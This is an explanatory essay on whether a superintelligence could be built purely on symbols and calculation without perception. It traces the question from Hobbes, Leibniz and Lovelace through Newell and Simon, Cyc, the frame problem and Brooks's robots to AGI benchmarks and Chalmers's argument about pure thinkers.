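# Could a superintelligence be built on symbols and calculation, without perception?

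## What does the proposal claim?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all cognitive domains. The proposal claims that such a system could work directly on symbols, numbers and the relations among them, without a camera, a microphone, a body or any memory of what things look or sound like. Symbols are discrete marks, such as digits, letters, chess notation and lines of code, that a system handles by rules about their form, whatever they stand for.

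The proposal is attractive because people already do much of their hardest thinking in written symbols, as in proofs, computer programs and tax codes. Critics reply that a machine built this way would not know what its symbols mean, would lack the common sense that people pick up by living among objects, or would have no contact with the facts.

"Without perception" could mean without human-like senses, without a body, or without any data from the world. A weather program has no human-like senses, but it receives a constant supply of data from thermometers and satellites. An image classifier on a server has no body, but it works on photographs. A program trained only on a library has neither senses nor a body, but it has second-hand data from the world, because the books record what other people saw. An argument that a superintelligence needs human-like senses may therefore not show that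 it needs a body, and an argument that it needs data from the world may allow that data to come from books.

### Four claims in one

The proposal runs together four claims, and a person can accept any of them while rejecting the rest:

1. The system takes no input from sensors.
2. The system stores no sensory patterns inside it.
3. People write the system's knowledge, or the system derives it from what they wrote; it does not learn from examples.
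4. The system has no body that acts.

The first claim concerns the modality of the input, such as text, images, sound or touch. Whether a program satisfies it depends on what counts as a sensor. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, define an agent as anything that senses and acts continuously in an environment, and they include digital agents, whose input signals are data. In this sense, a program that reads web pages senses the web, so almost no useful program satisfies the first claim. The more common usage is narrower and limits sensors to things that measure something physical, excluding keyboards.

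The second claim is that the system has no perceptual learning, meaning that it has not learned to store and recognise patterns in sensor data such as camera images or sound. A network that learned from a million photographs and then ran with the camera unplugged would satisfy the first claim but break the second. A thermostat does the reverse, since it has a sensor but stores nothing. The format of what a system stores is a separate question. An amodal representation is an internal representation in a format that belongs to no particular sense, while a modal one keeps the format of a sense such as sight, hearing or touch. Either kind could be used in a world model, which is an internal model that predicts how an environment changes, including in response to the system's own actions. For example, a world model could predict how a cup will fall from an equation or from stored images of many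 earlier falls.

The early symbolic programs matched the third claim exactly, since people wrote out their facts and rules by hand. Many present supporters of machine reasoning don't take the claim literally. They want a system that learns, but not from sensors. Researchers have even tried abstract pretraining, in which a network is first trained on data generated by simple algorithms. Because the network learns, this contradicts the third claim, but it follows the first two strictly because the data describe nothing in the world.

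The fourth claim concerns embodiment, which means having a body that senses and acts in a physical environment. Ma and Narayanan describe an intelligent agent without a body, a language model with tools and stored files that roams the internet with the goal of earning a set sum of money. It sells code fixes, data processing and small pieces of software, compares the returns and shifts its effort accordingly. A cooperative human moves the money, verifies identities and gets past the web pages that screen out bots, but the agent has to come up with all the ideas. The example fairly illustrates how much a system without a body might do, though the human acts for the agent and, when a screening page shows pictures, sees for it.

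None of the four claims is about grounding, which is whatever connects a symbol to the thing it stands for. A sensory link is one proposed form of grounding. Others have proposed that relations among symbols could provide some of it. Accepting any of the four claims would not settle this dispute.

Existing systems fit different combinations of the claims. The table uses two more terms. A text-only model is a language model (a network that learns to predict the next piece of a text) trained on text and code, with no images, sound or robot data. A multimodal model is trained on text together with images, sound, video or actions.

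| System | 1. No sensor input | 2. No stored sensory patterns | 3. Written or derived, not learned | 4. No acting body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written logic program | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Text-only model | Yes | Disputed | No | Yes |
| Multimodal model | No | No | No | Yes, unless it drives a robot |
| Chess or Go program trained on its own games | Yes | Yes | Partly: people write the rules, the program learns the skill | Yes |
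| Robot with learned control | No | No | No | No |

Only the logic program satisfies all four claims. The text-only model, which people most often cite as a mind made of symbols, fails the third, so its successes can't show that hand-written knowledge works. Its second cell is "disputed" because the model stores no pictures but was trained on many descriptions of how things look, and researchers disagree about what it retains from them. The game-playing program is closer to the spirit of the proposal. It reaches superhuman play with no data from outside the rules, but it deals only with a board that people can describe completely in a page.

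### Why arithmetic does not mark the boundary

Every digital computer only calculates, including the one inside a camera, so saying that the proposed machine would only calculate doesn't distinguish it from other computers. Here are three lists of nine integers.

| What it encodes | The list |
|---|---|
| A grey image, three pixels by three | 31, 218, 29, 30, 221, 33, 28, 219, 30 |
| The sentence "Ice melts" | 73, 99, 101, 32, 109, 101, 108, 116, 115 |
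| The equation "12+88=100" | 49, 50, 43, 56, 56, 61, 49, 48, 48 |

The image shows a bright vertical bar on a dark background. Its list runs along the rows from top to bottom, with 0 for black and 255 for white. The sentence and the equation use the standard computer code for characters, in which a capital I is 73 and the digit 1 is 49. A language model would instead split the text into tokens, the numbered units (a word, part of a word or other code) that it reads and predicts. It then replaces each token with an embedding, a longer list of numbers learned during training. A multimodal model turns patches of an image into similar lists. All three inputs then go through multiplications and additions, and someone who saw only the arithmetic would have trouble telling which was which.

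The two lists differ first in where their numbers come from. Light hitting a sensor set the image's values, and the small variation between 28 and 33 in the dark pixels is typical of noise from real sensors. If the bar had been one pixel further left, the image's list would have changed without anyone deciding to change it. A person chose the sentence, and its list would be the same even if ice did not melt.

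The lists also differ in structure. Adding 1 to every number in the image makes it imperceptibly lighter, because the numbers are magnitudes. The same change turns the sentence into "Jdf!nfmut" and the equation into "23,99>211", because character codes are labels, and 100 is no closer in meaning to 101 than to 32. The image also has a layout that the flat list does not show, in which the second, fifth and eighth entries form a column.

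The third difference is in how they can be used. A robot might steer by the bar, and a reader might use the sentence to decide when to grit a road. The equation is the only one whose truth a program can establish from the list alone. If the first 56 becomes 57, the equation reads "12+98=100", and a few lines of code can find the mistake. No program can establish from the nine numbers of "Ice melts" alone whether ice melts. This is a large part of why the proposal looks much stronger in mathematics than in, say, medicine.

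Someone could type the nine image values by hand, or a drawing program could produce them, and the list would look the same as if a sensor had recorded them. Whether data are sensory depends on where they came from. The first claim therefore has to be about the source of the machine's inputs, since what happens inside the machine looks the same either way.

### From Hobbes to the physical symbol system

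Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that reason is "nothing but reckoning", the adding and subtracting of the consequences of names. Histories of this idea usually start with him, but he is an awkward starting point because he thought the materials for this reckoning came from outside it. The same book opens by tracing every conception in the mind back to the organs of sense.

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz came closer to a method. In papers from 1679, he assigned numbers to simple concepts and multiplied those numbers to represent complex concepts. If "animal" is 2 and "rational" is 3, then "man", the rational animal, is 6, and "every man is an animal" is true because 2 divides 6. He hoped that people would one day settle disputes by calculating. The scheme turns a question about concepts into arithmetic, but someone must first analyse the concepts correctly and assign the numbers.

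In 1842 Luigi Menabrea, a military engineer from Turin, described Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine, and Ada Lovelace later translated his account and added long notes. In the *Sketch of The Analytical Engine*, Menabrea divides mathematical labour into a mechanical part, which follows fixed laws and can be carried out by matter, and a part that needs reasoning and belongs to the understanding. Lovelace's notes, in the copy at Classics in the History of Psychology, separate operations from the objects they act on, and she observes that different portions of the engine would handle the two. If operations are independent of their objects, the objects need not be quantities. She wrote that the engine "might act upon other things besides number", in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Analytical Engine Quotes*. Her example was music. If someone could express the relations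 of pitched sounds in the engine's notation, it might compose elaborate pieces, and it would do so without hearing any sound. Like Leibniz's proposal, hers depends on someone first putting the subject into suitable notation.

A century later, Alan Turing ended *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) by suggesting two ways to start developing thinking machines. One was to begin with a very abstract activity such as chess. The other was to give a machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teach it to understand and speak English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He said he did not know which was right and that people should try both.

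Just before that passage, Turing touches on all four claims separately. On sensors, he thought one need not worry too much about a machine's eyes or legs, so long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. On stored patterns, he put the brain's capacity at between 10^10 and 10^15 binary digits, inclined to the lower figures, and thought that most of it holds visual impressions and only a very small fraction serves the higher types of thinking. About 10^9 digits would be enough for his conversational test, "at any rate against a blind man". On written knowledge, he described two designs for a "child machine", one nearly blank and one with a complete system of logical inference built in and a store full of definitions and propositions, and he planned to educate either one. On bodies, he remarked only that a machine with no limbs could obey orders of a rather intellectual character,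 such as doing its homework. His estimate of the brain's storage was a guess, but it is an early form of the idea behind the whole proposal, that seeing takes up most of the machinery and thinking rather little.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon made the boldest statement in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), the published version of their Turing Award lecture. They defined a physical symbol system as one that contains symbols, which are physical patterns; expressions, which are structures made of symbols; and processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. Their central claim, the physical symbol system hypothesis, is that "a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action."

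Newell and Simon use "necessary" to mean that any system showing general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. They use "sufficient" to mean that people could organise any large enough physical symbol system so that it shows general intelligence. "General intelligent action" has the same scope as human action. In any real situation, the system can behave in ways that suit its ends and adapt to its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity. Newell and Simon insist that their claim is an empirical generalisation, which could be false and which no one can prove by logic alone.

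The hypothesis claims that intelligence is symbol processing, including the intelligence used in perception and movement. People often misread it as claiming that intelligence needs no senses. Newell and Simon place the symbol system in a world that contains more than the system's own expressions. An expression designates an object if it allows the system to affect that object or to behave in ways that depend on it. A symbol that could neither affect a river nor be affected by one would therefore not designate a river. The object may also be internal, as in the list-processing languages of the 1950s, where symbols pointed to further lists of symbols. So a machine sealed off from the world could still have many symbols that designate, but they would designate only its own structures. Newell and Simon's evidence that symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence includes programs that interpret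 visual scenes and programs for hand-eye coordination. Their hypothesis covers perception without saying whether intelligence requires it, so it leaves the first and fourth claims undecided.

### How much of the answer is definition?

Whether a machine without perception could be superintelligent depends partly on which abilities one counts. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 of an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes both, along with a 2025 Google DeepMind statement that equates artificial general intelligence (AGI) with matching humans at most cognitive tasks. If recognising a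 face or judging a painting is a cognitive domain of interest, a system that cannot take in an image falls short of Bostrom's standard in those domains. It might still meet Bostrom's or DeepMind's definition overall, depending on how many such gaps "virtually all" and "most" allow.

Good's version contains a way round the problem. He counted designing machines as an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and presumably some of those could see. The proposal then claims only that a superintelligence could start without perception. Whether it would stay that way is a separate question, and I see no reason why its goals would limit it to symbols.

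Other definitions exclude physical tasks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts that Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework (Morris and colleagues, 2023) rates systems by depth, meaning performance on particular tasks, and by breadth across tasks. The framework measures breadth over non-physical tasks. Under such a rule, the fourth claim would not lower a system's rating, but the first still might, since reading an X-ray is non-physical work.

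The most detailed recent attempt is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines AGI as matching or exceeding the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results, and gives ten domains 10 points each. Two of the domains are visual processing and auditory processing. A third is working memory, where 8 of the 10 points go to auditory, visual and cross-modal tasks. That ties 28 of the 100 points directly to sight and sound, so a text-only system that was perfect at everything else would score about 72. The figure is approximate because six of the 28 points reward producing images and speech rather than perceiving them, and a few tests in other domains also use pictures or voices.

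Their scores for actual models suggest that the models had larger gaps than perception. GPT-4, which they rated as unable to handle images or audio, scored 27 of the 72 points available without perception. GPT-5 scored 57 in 2025, losing 16 of the 28 points for perception and 27 of the other 72. Ten of those 27 were for long-term memory storage, where it scored zero.

The version of the human theory set out in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities, including olfactory, tactile and kinesthetic ones. Hendrycks and colleagues keep sight and hearing but deliberately leave out touch and motor skills, because they want to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". A defender of the proposal could ask why the same reasoning does not exclude sight and hearing. Hendrycks and colleagues also acknowledge that their equal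 weights are one possible choice among many.

The total score depends as much on how one combines the domains as on their weights. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) observes that an extreme deficiency in one faculty usually impairs a person's functioning, and it varies an exponent that controls how far strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. With an ordinary average, the perfect text-only system scores 72. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, its two zeros make the total zero. That is hard to accept as a measure of intelligence, since a brilliant adult who had never been able to see would also score zero.

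Definitions of intelligence that aren't based on human test batteries can answer the question either way. Ma and Narayanan count a system as intelligent if it has motivation, can predict, understands causes and learns from experience. They don't require sense organs, and they explicitly say that physical intuition is unnecessary. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, consider symphonies and complex scientific theories, and name embodiment as one of four ingredients that such achievements need besides language. They attribute chatbots' current limits to the lack of a body and an apparent lack of awareness.

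Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to ranking machines as subhuman, human-level or superhuman, because this assumes that minds can be placed, at least roughly, on a single line. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are very many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to weight them, so any single score depends on choices that others could reasonably make differently. Vision is one of their examples. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes highly complex processing, and it is unclear whether this belongs in the same construct as solving verbal puzzles, but leaving it out excludes a large part of most people's cognition.

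They expect future systems to be "strange", superhuman at some things and poor at others that people find trivial. They think such systems are more likely than a machine that beats people at virtually every intellectual task. A machine that outdid every mathematician but could not tell a strawberry from a toy poodle would fit their description. Whether it would meet Bostrom's definition is unclear, because that depends on how many domains like visual recognition there are and on who draws up the list of domains.

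## What happened when programs reasoned over hand-written symbols?

From the 1950s to the 1980s, much artificial intelligence research followed the proposal closely. People wrote facts and rules as symbols, and programs drew conclusions from them. The programs did well in logic and in small artificial worlds but badly with everyday matters. Critics have explained this weakness in several ways, and only some of their explanations would also count against a machine that lacks perception.

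### How such a program reaches a conclusion

A symbolic program stores facts as sentences in a formal logic. Its rules of inference determine which new sentences it may derive from the ones it has, and a search procedure selects which sentences to combine next.

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, work through an example. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? The description doesn't mention a smile, so someone has to give the program some common sense first:

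- People love their children.
- A person's daughter is one of their children.
- Taking one's first step is a significant accomplishment.
- If you see an event, you know who did what.
- Learning of a significant accomplishment by someone you love makes you happy.
- When something makes you happy, you smile.

Each of these is a formula in the program. The first one reads (∀x)(∀y)((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y)), or "for any x and y, if x is a person and a parent of y, then x loves y". The program then adds the opposite of what it hopes to show, "this person is not smiling", and looks for a contradiction:

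1. Daughters are children and people love their children, so people love their daughters.
2. This person therefore loves this daughter.
3. The daughter has never walked before, so this is her first step and a significant accomplishment.
4. The person sees it happen, so the person knows that she did it.
5. Someone the person loves has accomplished something significant, so the person is happy.
6. The person therefore smiles, which contradicts the added sentence. The program rejects that sentence and answers yes.

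The program has no picture of a smile. If someone replaced "Smiling" with "G0047" throughout, every step would still go through.

The hard part is choosing which sentences to combine. The example has eight sentences, counting the description and the added one, and they form 28 pairs. Ten million sentences form about 50 trillion pairs, and nearly all of them yield no useful conclusion.

The premises are also only usually true, so Lenat and Marcus call the result a strong argument rather than a proof. Longer chains of reasoning are less reliable. If each step held 99% of the time, independently of the others, every step in a hundred-step chain would hold only about 37% of the time.

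### Logic and toy blocks

Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw completed the Logic Theorist in 1956. They gave it the axioms and rules of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program worked backwards from a theorem, looking for axioms or earlier theorems that would yield it. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter 2, and its proof of theorem 2.85 was shorter than the book's. Gryz's *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* counts the program among the field's impressive early results. But logic suited the method unusually well, because the axioms and rules contained everything relevant to whether a theorem followed.

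SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT between 1968 and 1970, seemed to go much further because it handled English. A user typed instructions and questions about coloured blocks in a box, and the program moved the blocks and answered. It had no camera or arm. The blocks existed only as entries in its own data, so its description of them could not be wrong or out of date. No block could chip, roll under a table or belong to somebody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* reports the general objection that in such microworlds the set of potentially relevant statements is fixed and known in advance. The real world has no such set. A request to pack the blocks away before the baby wakes up involves facts about sleep, noise, choking and parents, none of which Winograd had reason to write down.

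### Cyc

In 1984, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, which Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, describes as an effort to codify all of common sense in a form that machines could interpret. Lenat expected that people would need to enter knowledge by hand only at the start. Once Cyc had enough background knowledge, he expected it to learn the rest by reading, and then by running its own experiments. Around 1990, he expected the reading to begin in about 1995.

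Cyc's staff set out to record the knowledge that encyclopedias leave out because every reader already has it. Lenat (1995) gives examples: nobody eats while asleep, you can usually see other people's noses but not their hearts, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

To find such facts, the staff took random pieces of text and looked for places where the writer had relied on the reader to resolve an ambiguity. In one of Lenat and Marcus's examples, someone leads a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", and "its" obviously refers to the horse. Changing "head" to "roof" makes "its" refer to the barn. A staff member would note from this pair that horses have heads, that barns have roofs and that barns don't have heads. They would then generalise each note as far as possible ("animals have heads") and add related facts, such as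 that two horses never share a head and that a horse keeps the same one for life.

Cyc's staff saved a lot of work by writing general rules. They would have needed on the order of a hundred million rules to tell Cyc that a moose is not a mouse, and so on for every pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. Instead, they connected Cyc to the standard biological classification and added a single rule that two groups share no members unless one falls under the other.

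Reasoning fast enough was as hard as entering the facts. Most symbolic systems gain speed by using a simple logic, but a simple logic cannot express a sentence like "he is afraid that she believes he lied". Cyc's language could, but a general theorem prover ran extremely slowly on it. The team therefore wrote special-purpose reasoners, such as one that looks up whether one place lies inside another and one that balances chemical equations. By 2023 Cyc had over 1,100 of them, with the general prover as a last resort. Lenat admitted in a footnote that the general prover had timed out on more than a million consecutive queries, and that the team had quietly switched it off about ten years earlier. The only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

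Building Cyc took four decades and 2,000 person-years. According to Yuxi Liu's archival history, quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (mjtsai, 2025), the project produced about 30 million assertions and cost $200 million. That is roughly $7 and eight minutes of work per assertion, though some of the money and time went into Cyc's reasoning programs.

Cyc could draw inferences that few other programs of its time could. According to Lenat and Marcus, it could work out how many thumbs Lincoln's maternal grandmother's mother had, and it could produce arguments a hundred steps long in seconds, with the origin of each fact attached. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, it took statistical links between mutations and diseases and looked for a causal chain to explain each one. One ten-step chain led from a mutation to early osteoporosis and also predicted slightly raised vitamin D, which the researchers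 could check in the patient records. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that Cyc flagged a possible case of insider dealing because an organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other. The inference relied on the everyday knowledge that people who sit next to each other know each other, which databases rarely include.

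But for each new customer, staff still interviewed experts and went through documents to put the knowledge in. Lenat, who ran the project, and Marcus concede that Cyc's knowledge was often not broad or deep enough, its English often not good enough, and its reasoning often too slow. Cyc never became able to learn the rest by reading, and Liu concludes that the project failed. It is hard to judge how badly it failed, because Cycorp, Lenat's company, published no systematic evaluation and the strongest claims about Cyc come from the people who built it.

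### Skill, background and the frame problem

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been predicting this kind of trouble since the 1960s. He argued that everyday competence is mostly skill. People don't consult a list of facts to ride a bicycle or stand at a comfortable distance from a stranger, and no list would reproduce what they do. He also argued that facts are useless without a sense of which ones matter now. If a program can recognise a context only by its relevant features, and only a broader context determines which features are relevant, the programmer faces "a regress of contexts" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

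Cyc's history partly supports him. Lenat and Marcus themselves doubt that even English can express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener. But when Cyc was too slow at a task, the team showed its laborious reasoning to human experts and asked how they avoided it. The experts could often explain a shortcut, which the team then programmed, so some expertise can be written down. However, the team had to add the shortcuts one at a time, and 1,100 of them did not produce general competence.

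The frame problem is a more precise version of the worry about relevance. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes identified it in 1969 as a difficulty in logic. Suppose a program has one rule that painting an object gives it the new colour and another that moving it gives it the new position. If someone paints a red object blue in the house and then moves it to the garden, the program cannot infer that the object is still blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour.

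The obvious fix is to add rules, called frame axioms, such as that moving an object doesn't change its colour and that painting it doesn't change its position. A program needs one for almost every combination of an action and a property, so 100 actions and 50 properties would require nearly 5,000 axioms.

Researchers wanted a single default rule that things stay as they are unless there is reason to think otherwise. Classical logic cannot express this rule, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. The default conclusion that an object keeps its color when moved, for example, has to be withdrawn if someone moves the object into a pot of paint. They spent years building logics that allow this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

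Philosophers such as Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor saw a larger problem behind it. A robot making tea takes a cup from the cupboard and updates its record of where the cup is. If there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too, but the room's temperature and the date have not changed. The robot has to find the few facts it should revise among millions without checking them all. It could consider only the relevant ones, but relevance depends on the task. If the robot were cleaning the cupboard, the relevant fact would be that the shelf is now bare where the cup stood. Most programs update only what the action directly affects, which takes little computation but leaves the spoon's recorded location wrong.

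This is a serious objection to storing knowledge as a very large list of sentences, but a much weaker one to doing without senses, since the tea-making robot presumably has a camera and still has the problem.

### Brooks and the world as its own model

A robot with a camera, however, could get around this problem by looking in the cup. Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, built a research programme on this idea. He wrote that the world "is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot that senses it often enough has little need for an internal description. Under his physical grounding hypothesis, an intelligent system must have its representations grounded in the physical world. He concluded that such a system has to extract all its knowledge from physical sensors.

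Brooks's robots had layers of simple behaviours in place of a central reasoner. His first robot, Allen, used sonar. The bottom layer treated each sonar echo as a push away from the object, stronger the closer the object was, and the sum of the pushes set the robot's direction. A second layer made it wander by choosing a new heading about every ten seconds. A third picked out distant places and steered towards them while the bottom layer kept avoiding obstacles. Allen did not store a map of the room. Two later robots, the toy cars Tom and Jerry, ran three such layers on a single chip with 256 logic gates, and they could chase a moving object without hitting it.

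Brooks also appealed to evolution. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and insects about 450 million years ago, while writing is less than 5,000 years old. He inferred that moving and sensing are the hard part of intelligence, and that language and reason are rather simple once a creature can move and sense. The observation behind this later became known as Moravec's paradox. But how long an ability took to evolve is weak evidence of its difficulty, because evolution has no goal and reason may have offered little advantage earlier. Brooks considered a different objection, that symbols were the key invention and engineers could start from there. He answered that robots using symbols performed worse than his own. This was a fair point about robots in 1990, but it was evidence only about getting around a room.

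Looking at the world also cannot always replace describing it. An engineer cannot look at a bridge that nobody has built, and a doctor choosing between two treatments can observe the result of only one. Dreyfus shared Brooks's dislike of internal descriptions but thought the early robots avoided the frame problem without solving it, because they responded only to fixed features of their surroundings and not to changes in what mattered.

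### Was hand-entry the fault?

Cyc had no senses, and people wrote its knowledge by hand as explicit logic. Its failure alone does not show which of these was the cause. Text-only models help to separate the two because they also have no senses, but their knowledge is not hand-written logic.

In 2012 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing machine intelligence with pairs of sentences like those about the horse and the barn, in which changing a word or two changes what a pronoun refers to. He called them Winograd schemas, after SHRDLU's author, and designed them to require common sense. By 2019, language models trained on text were getting about 90% of the original set right. Some of the questions were easier than he intended, because the answer followed from which words commonly occur together, and the models did worse on sets designed to prevent this. Even so, the models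 got these results without hand-written rules about things like barns and heads.

The most basic facts are so obvious that nobody writes them down, and Lenat reasonably concluded that a program could not learn them from text. Lenat and Marcus repeat the argument and report that ChatGPT gave a wrong answer when they asked whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe. But a program can learn a fact from text that never states it. Few people ever write that barns have no heads, but they constantly write about horses tossing their heads and roofs leaking in barns, and a system that learns to predict such sentences can pick up that horses have heads and barns don't.

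Text-only models later conversed in fluent English about almost any subject. Cyc needed that ability to learn by reading but never had it. Since the text-only models had no senses either, a lack of senses cannot be the reason Cyc lacked it. Dreyfus seems to have been right that people could not supply the background as a list of facts. He also thought that having it depends on having a body, which now looks doubtful, at least for conversation. Brooks's requirement that all knowledge come from physical sensors looks even more doubtful, because these models got none of theirs that way.

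Text-only models learn from examples, store what they learn as numbers in a network, and use vastly more data and computing power than Cyc did. Because they differ in all these ways, comparing them with Cyc doesn't show that hand-entry was its only fault. Cyc's general theorem prover would still have timed out even if nobody had needed to enter the 30 million assertions by hand.

The other weakness is that both systems worked from second-hand observations, so neither is much evidence about a machine with no data from the world. The person who told Cyc that noses are visible and hearts are not had seen noses, and so had the people who wrote the models' training text.

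### The case for keeping the symbols

Cyc failed as a complete mind, but its kind of reasoning may still be useful as part of one. Lenat and Marcus argue that it is, because language models produce plausible text, while a logical system works out what follows from its premises. They mention a court that sanctioned lawyers for citing six cases a chatbot had invented. A system that had to show the source of each claim could have caught the mistake before the lawyers filed.

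They propose several ways to combine the two. Cyc could look for arguments against a model's claims, or generate billions of obvious truths for a model to train on. It could also draw long chains of consequences from a conversation and pass them to the model to put into English. A model could translate ordinary text into Cyc's language, so people wouldn't have to enter it by hand.

They tried the translation with GPT-3, using a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The output looked nearly right at first, but several predicates were wrong and it had the date touching the object. They thought this garbled version might still be easier for Cyc to process than the English. They argue for trying a combined system but report no measured result for one. Language models have since become much better at formal languages.

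Measured results have come from narrower neurosymbolic systems, which combine a neural network with explicit symbolic reasoning. In Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry2 (2025), a language model generates extra points and lines to add to a geometry problem, and a symbolic engine uses fixed rules to derive everything that follows from them. If this doesn't produce a proof, the model generates different additions. The system solved 42 of 50 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiads of 2000 to 2024, while its predecessor solved 27. The engine does the same kind of work as the Logic Theorist, but the network searches for promising steps, which is where older programs often got stuck.

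Program search divides the labour similarly. In AlphaEvolve (2025), also from Google DeepMind, a language model proposes changes to code, and an automatic evaluator runs and scores each version. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires.

Both systems work without a camera, but they depend on a checker that people could specify completely, and common sense has no such checker. One of Lenat and Marcus's examples of Cyc's reasoning starts from the premise that most residents of Vitoria, Spain, speak mainly Basque at home, and concludes that Fred, who lives there, probably does too. Most people in Vitoria actually speak Spanish at home. The conclusion follows from the premise, so finding the mistake would take outside information, such as a census table, rather than more reasoning over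 the same entries.

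## Does thinking require senses?

Cyc's failure did not settle whether a machine needs senses. Philosophers have asked more directly whether anything could think if it had never sensed. Aristotle wrote that the soul never thinks without an image, and Hume traced all simple ideas to impressions. Plato and Descartes held that the intellect can work without the senses.

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) sides with Plato and Descartes in arguing that thinking does not require senses. He wants to rebut the common argument that language models do not really think because real thought requires senses and they have none. He does not claim that language models do think.

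### A thinker that has never sensed anything

Chalmers calls this premise the sense-thought thesis. Stated precisely, the thesis is that anything that thinks must be able to sense or have been able to sense earlier. A person who lost every sense at forty could therefore still think. The thesis covers all possible thinkers, including machines. Aristotle and Aquinas accepted it for humans but not for God or the angels.

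Chalmers defines sensing broadly, which makes the thesis that thinking requires sensing harder to refute, because a thinker can meet the requirement in more ways. On his definition, a system senses if it has inputs from the outside world, rich sensory experience, or internal representations that work like pictures. Feeling the position of one's own limbs also counts.

A single possible counterexample would refute the claim that thinking requires senses. Chalmers calls such a counterexample a pure thinker, a being that thinks but has never been able to sense and has no mental imagery. The classic approximation comes from the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who imagined a man created fully formed and floating in space, with his eyes covered, no air moving against his skin and his limbs not touching each other. Avicenna was sure that the man would affirm his own existence, but not that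 of his limbs or of anything outside him. The floating man isn't quite a pure thinker, because he could see if someone uncovered his eyes, and he may feel his own heartbeat.

Chalmers therefore turns to a machine with no inputs or outputs. It starts by judging that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Nothing in this description seems contradictory. Chalmers adds the principle that whatever is conceivable at first sight is possible, unless something defeats either the claim that it is conceivable or the inference that it is therefore possible. If nothing does, pure thinkers are possible and the sense-thought thesis is false.

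### Could thinking have a hidden ingredient?

People could imagine water without hydrogen before chemists discovered that water contains it. Someone might similarly discover that all thinking consists of some underlying state that requires senses. Chalmers's machine would then only be doing something that resembles thinking, which he calls "schminking".

He considers five theories that might supply such an ingredient. Each has a weak version that applies to some thoughts and a strong version that applies to all of them, and only the strong version would rule out pure thinkers.

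Concept empiricism holds that concepts consist partly of sensory experience or representation. This is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two". According to externalism, the content of a thought depends on the thinker's surroundings. Hilary Putnam argued that nobody could think about water without some connection to actual water, but his argument doesn't apply to "two plus two is four". On the extended mind thesis, which Chalmers helped to devise, a notebook can be part of someone's mind if it does what memory would otherwise do. The argument for this relies on comparing the notebook with processes inside the head, so it assumes that some thinking happens there. In embodied and enactive theories, thinking consists partly of bodily processes or movement. Chalmers allows that arithmetic may involve mental action, but he sees little reason to think that it involves muscles.

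He calls these arguments quick and far from conclusive, and accepts that someone may yet discover a deep link between sensing and human thought. But four of the five theories are mainly about people, and even solid evidence about how people think would not rule out a machine that thinks differently.

### What a pure thinker could think about

A pure thinker would be limited, and language would remove only some of its limits. Chalmers compares the pure thinker with a "thinker/talker" that also receives and produces language, through a digital channel rather than eyes or ears.

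| Subject | Pure thinker | Pure thinker with language |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and logic | Yes | Yes, and it can learn other people's results |
| Itself and its thoughts | Yes | Yes |
| Laws relating unknown quantities | Mostly as speculation | Yes, with what people tell it as evidence |
| Barack Obama, or water | Only under a description | Yes |
| Space | As mathematics | As mathematics |
| The colour red | In part | In part |
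| Riding a bicycle | In theory only | In theory only |

The third row matters most for science. A pure thinker has the concepts of cause, law, object and quantity, so it can hypothesize that three quantities are related by a certain law, but it cannot know which quantities they are. If it can observe its own thoughts, it might even develop a small science of them and infer what causes them. Chalmers describes such a being as a largely structural thinker, which grasps how things are related but not what they are like.

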